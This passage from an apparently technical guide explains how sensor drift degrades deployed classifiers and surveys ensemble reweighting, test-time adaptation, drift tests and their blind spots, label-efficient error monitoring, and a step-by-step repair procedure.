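Each weight β usually reflects the classifier's accuracy on the newest labelled batch. In 2015, *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Two-Dimensional Classifier Ensemble* also weighted the ten pairwise classifiers, such as "ammonia or acetone", inside each five-gas classifier. The resulting ensemble was more accurate than single classifiers and simpler ensembles on most later batches of the three-year record. According to the paper, ensembles still degrade as drift continues.

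It also found that the weights changed sharply whenever a new classifier joined. The newest classifier usually received the largest weight. The ensemble scored it on its own training data, which is a form of leakage. The paper instead attributes the large weight to a short gap between that training data and the newest batch, but the two were the same. Reserving the newest batch for scoring avoids the leakage but leaves one fewer classifier, and accuracy fell. Scoring every classifier on all the labelled batches together gave the steadiest weights and slightly better accuracy than the original method.

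An ensemble can only combine relationships that its members have learned. If a sensor drifts beyond anything in the labelled batches, every member may be wrong, and choosing better weights requires new labels.

### Adaptation without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed classifier using the unlabelled data it receives. The simplest method recalculates the averages and standard deviations that a neural network uses to rescale its inputs or internal values. Other methods adjust the network to make its predictions more confident, on the assumption that confident predictions are more often right.

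*REFIT* (Tang, 2026) compares such methods on recordings from body-worn motion sensors. The table shows the accuracy of activity classifiers after simulated changes to one sensor. The paper's own method, also called REFIT, tries several kinds of correction and applies the one that best restores simple statistics of the training data, such as the direction of gravity. It then recalculates the averages and standard deviations.

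| Change to the sensor | No adaptation (%) | New averages and standard deviations (%) | REFIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| Offset | 33.7 | 86.0 | 86.1 |
| Gain error | 39.8 | 80.1 | 85.8 |
| Turned | 19.6 | 34.3 | 71.4 |
| Mirrored | 38.0 | 46.7 | 83.8 |

Rescaling repairs an offset and most of a gain error. It cannot move gravity back to the axis where the classifier expects it, so a turned sensor needs a different kind of correction. In real recordings where the wearers had attached some of the sensors themselves, REFIT raised accuracy from 54.7% to 95.5%, while the best other method reached 82.7%.

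REFIT also estimates the accuracy of the corrected classifier from the share of confident predictions, and prompts the user to refit the sensor if the estimate is low. On real changes of position, this estimate distinguished successful corrections from failed ones with an AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.686 for the same estimate made before correction. A rule based on the post-correction estimate kept 85% of the successful corrections and rejected 95% of the failures.

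All these methods need varied data. In the earlier two-class example, with averages of −1 and +1, if a batch contained only the upper class, subtracting the batch's average would raise the error on that class from 15.9% to 50%, even though the sensor had not drifted. Tang saw a similar effect on one dataset with simulated refitting. Corrections based on 256 randomly chosen windows gave 85.1% accuracy, but those based on 256 consecutive windows, about 21 minutes of movement, gave 50.1%.

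Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, describe the loss of information mathematically. If the dependence between data i steps apart is at most ρⁱ, they show that a batch of B cases is worth at least

B / (1 + 4√ρ/(1 − √ρ))

independent cases for estimating an update. With ρ = 0.81, this cautious figure gives a batch of 64 the value of fewer than two. Their theory also requires the label-free objective to point in roughly the same direction as the true loss. More confident predictions are no improvement if they are confidently wrong.

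Correlated inputs can make adaptation fail completely. *ADVMEM* (Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptation on pictures of tracked objects in 21 classes, with simulated noise, blur and weather added. With the pictures in random order, the unadapted network's error was 62.4%, and the best method, SHOT-IM, lowered it to 39.3%. When successive pictures showed the same object, as in a video, SHOT-IM's error was 94.7%, about the same as random guessing. RoTTA, a method designed for correlated data, had an error of 51.3%, but this rose to 79.3% when objects of the same class also came one after another. Order does not affect an unadapted network's error, so RoTTA probably did worse than no adaptation in that last test.

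Test-time adaptation can fail on wearable sensor data as well as on images. In *Temporal Structure Matters for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation in Wearable Human Activity Recognition*, Zhou, Xie and Jie (2026) trained classifiers on one person and adapted them to another, keeping the recordings in time order. On one dataset, four of eight existing methods scored lower on average than the unadapted classifier, and on the other, seven did. The worst method lowered macro-F1 from 66.9 to 23.7.

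The successful methods used the order of the data as evidence. The researchers' own method keeps its previous answer while the new features resemble those expected for that activity, and otherwise lets it change. It raised macro-F1 from 66.9 to 76.7 on the first dataset and from 41.4 to 48.8 on the second. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also uses the order of inputs, with an optional check that moves its predictions back towards the original classifier's when the order is uninformative. These tests involved new people, not ageing sensors, so they are stronger evidence that correlated data is a danger than that either method helps against sensor drift.

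### Testing inputs and outputs for change

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of readings could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between the shares of readings below each possible value:

D = max_x |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If motor temperatures again average 60 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C, a thermometer offset of 3 °C produces a gap of 0.12. If the readings are independent, each set needs about 260 of them for a gap this size to reach the usual 5% threshold for an alarm.

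When drift is slow, the choice of reference data matters more than the choice of test. If a thermometer drifts by 0.01 °C a day, its readings shift by only 0.07 °C from one week to the next, and detecting that would take about 470,000 readings a week. Measured against a fixed reference from the first week, the same drift reaches 3 °C after 300 days, and detecting it takes only 260 readings. Larger samples generally help, as *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found with two monitoring tools, but collecting them delays the alarm.

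Testing features one at a time creates two more problems. With 128 features and a 5% threshold for each, about six will trigger false alarms in every comparison. Separate tests also miss changes in how features relate to one another. If someone swaps the thermometer cables on two similar motors, each input keeps its usual distribution, but each temperature reading is now paired with the vibration reading from the other motor.

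An engineer can also apply the same tests to the classifier's scores, which reduces many features to a few numbers and ignores drift that does not affect the output. Landers's monitoring score combines information about the inputs and the classifier by multiplying the squared speed of the inputs by the classifier's squared sensitivity in the direction of movement. Averaged over three periods, it had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the size of the next change in risk on both the Air Quality and Tetouan data. This correlation is too weak for the score to serve as an alarm by itself.

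None of these tests can reliably tell harmless drift from harmful drift. If summer warms every motor by 3 °C, the readings average 63 °C and the alarm sounds correctly for 4.5% of motors. If instead the motors stay the same and the thermometers read 3 °C too high, the readings have exactly the same distribution and the alarm again sounds for 4.5% of motors, but about half of those alarms are false.

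Any test that uses only the readings and the classifier's outputs is equally likely to raise an alarm in both situations, however much data it has. Accuracy can also fall when the inputs do not change, as in the causal drift simulation. A label-free test can therefore detect a loss of accuracy only with an extra assumption about how the inputs and labels are related.

Recent methods make such assumptions to ignore harmless changes. Some train a second model to estimate the classifier's errors, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, instead briefly retrain part of a classifier to contradict its own predictions on new data while still answering correctly on a small labelled set from the original conditions. If it can do both easily, the new data are probably unlike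 the original data, and the method raises an alarm.

On 14 datasets, this method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The proof that it detects harmful shifts applies only to extreme shifts, and the required condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it. The method would also treat the warm summer and the faulty thermometers alike, because both produce the same unlabelled readings.

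### Streams whose drift escapes detection

Many detectors compare the average distribution in one window of time with that in another. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out exactly which changes such detectors miss. They mix two distributions P and Q in proportions that vary over time:

D_t = f(t)P + (1 − f(t))Q

The stream drifts if f is not constant. Even with unlimited data, a detector misses the drift if f has the same average in both windows of every pair the detector compares.

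| Windows compared | Drift that the detector misses |
|---|---|
| Two adjacent sliding windows of length l | Any pattern that repeats with period l |
| A fixed early window and a sliding window of length l | A later pattern with period l and the same average as the early window |
| All data so far and the next window | Any early pattern, followed by a constant mixture equal to its average |

For a finite stream, the researchers write each comparison as a row of weights, with positive weights for readings in one window, negative weights for those in the other and zeros elsewhere. They collect the rows in a matrix W and look for mixing proportions v, one for each reading, that satisfy Wv = 0. Drawing each reading with its own proportion produces a stream that drifts while every comparison balances. In 500 runs with streams of 1,000 readings, the detectors missed the drift almost exactly where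 the theory predicted.

A detector can miss a change even when no attacker is involved. If interference corrupts a sensor every night, a detector that compares one whole day with the next will find no difference. With a second detector that uses a different window length, fewer patterns go undetected. Detectors that search for any change within a single window do not have this weakness.

Matching a drift detector's window length to a regular cycle can reduce alarms from expected changes. In pressure data from a water network, a detector with one-day windows raised alarms at weekends, while one-week windows mainly picked out a leak. Windows of six and a half days did not cancel the weekly pattern in the same way.

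### Measuring accuracy with a few labels

If the true labels soon become available, an engineer can monitor the error directly. In their 2023 survey, Hinder and colleagues consider this reasonable for deciding when to update a classifier, but unsuitable for detecting drift in general, because drift need not affect the loss. A thermometer can drift for months before any motor comes close enough to the threshold for the drift to matter.

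When labels are expensive, a small random sample can correct an estimate made from unlabelled data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to provide provisional labels. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error = (provisional error on unlabelled cases) + (true error − provisional error on labelled cases)

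Suppose the classifier disagrees with a second model's provisional labels on 8% of 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 cases with true labels, it disagrees with the provisional labels on 9% and with the true labels on 12%. The estimated error rate is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%. This correction removes the bias even if the second model is poor, but a poor model makes the estimate less precise.

The monitor raises an alarm when a cautious lower limit on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper limit on the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, without assumptions about the kind of drift. The labelled cases have to be independent random draws from current data, so labels that exist only because a customer complained would not qualify.

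A monitor that averages the error over all the time since deployment is slow to detect late faults. If the error is 5% for 300 days and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 150 days to reach 10%, even with perfect measurements. An engineer who expects sudden faults should also run a monitor that covers only recent data.

### From alarm to repair

Reference measurements show whether the sensor is still accurate, while fresh labels show whether the classifier's answers are right. The sequence below begins with the checks that need no labels.

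| Step | What to do | What to do next | Fresh labels needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the records | Look for new units, software versions, devices and missing readings | Reverse any change that loses no information, and otherwise continue | No |
| 2. Check the sensor | Measure reference samples at two or more known values | If the readings have changed, go to step 3, and otherwise go to step 4 | No, but the true values must be known |
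| 3. Repair the sensor | Correct an offset or gain error, and replace a sensor that is stuck or too noisy | Test the repair on reference values not used to calculate it | No |
| 4. Measure the error | Label a random sample of recent cases | If the error is acceptable, keep the classifier and add the new conditions to the monitor's reference data | Yes |
| 5. Find out what changed | Compare class frequencies, and the labels of cases with similar true quantities, with the old data | Adjust for new class frequencies, or retrain if the labels follow a new rule | Yes |
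| 6. Test the repair | Compare the old and repaired classifiers on labelled cases that played no part in the repair | Install the better one and keep the other as a fallback | Yes |

Step 4 also belongs in the routine schedule, because some harmful changes never trigger the input alarms. Labeling about 200 randomly chosen inputs is enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within roughly 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to notice a serious failure. If errors on one class would be especially harmful, that class needs its own sample.

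Unlabelled adaptation fits best at step 3, when the engineer knows what kind of change has occurred and the recent data cover all the usual classes. An automatic update before step 2 could adapt the classifier to a real change in the motors as if it were a sensor fault, and remove the evidence the engineer needs to tell the two apart.
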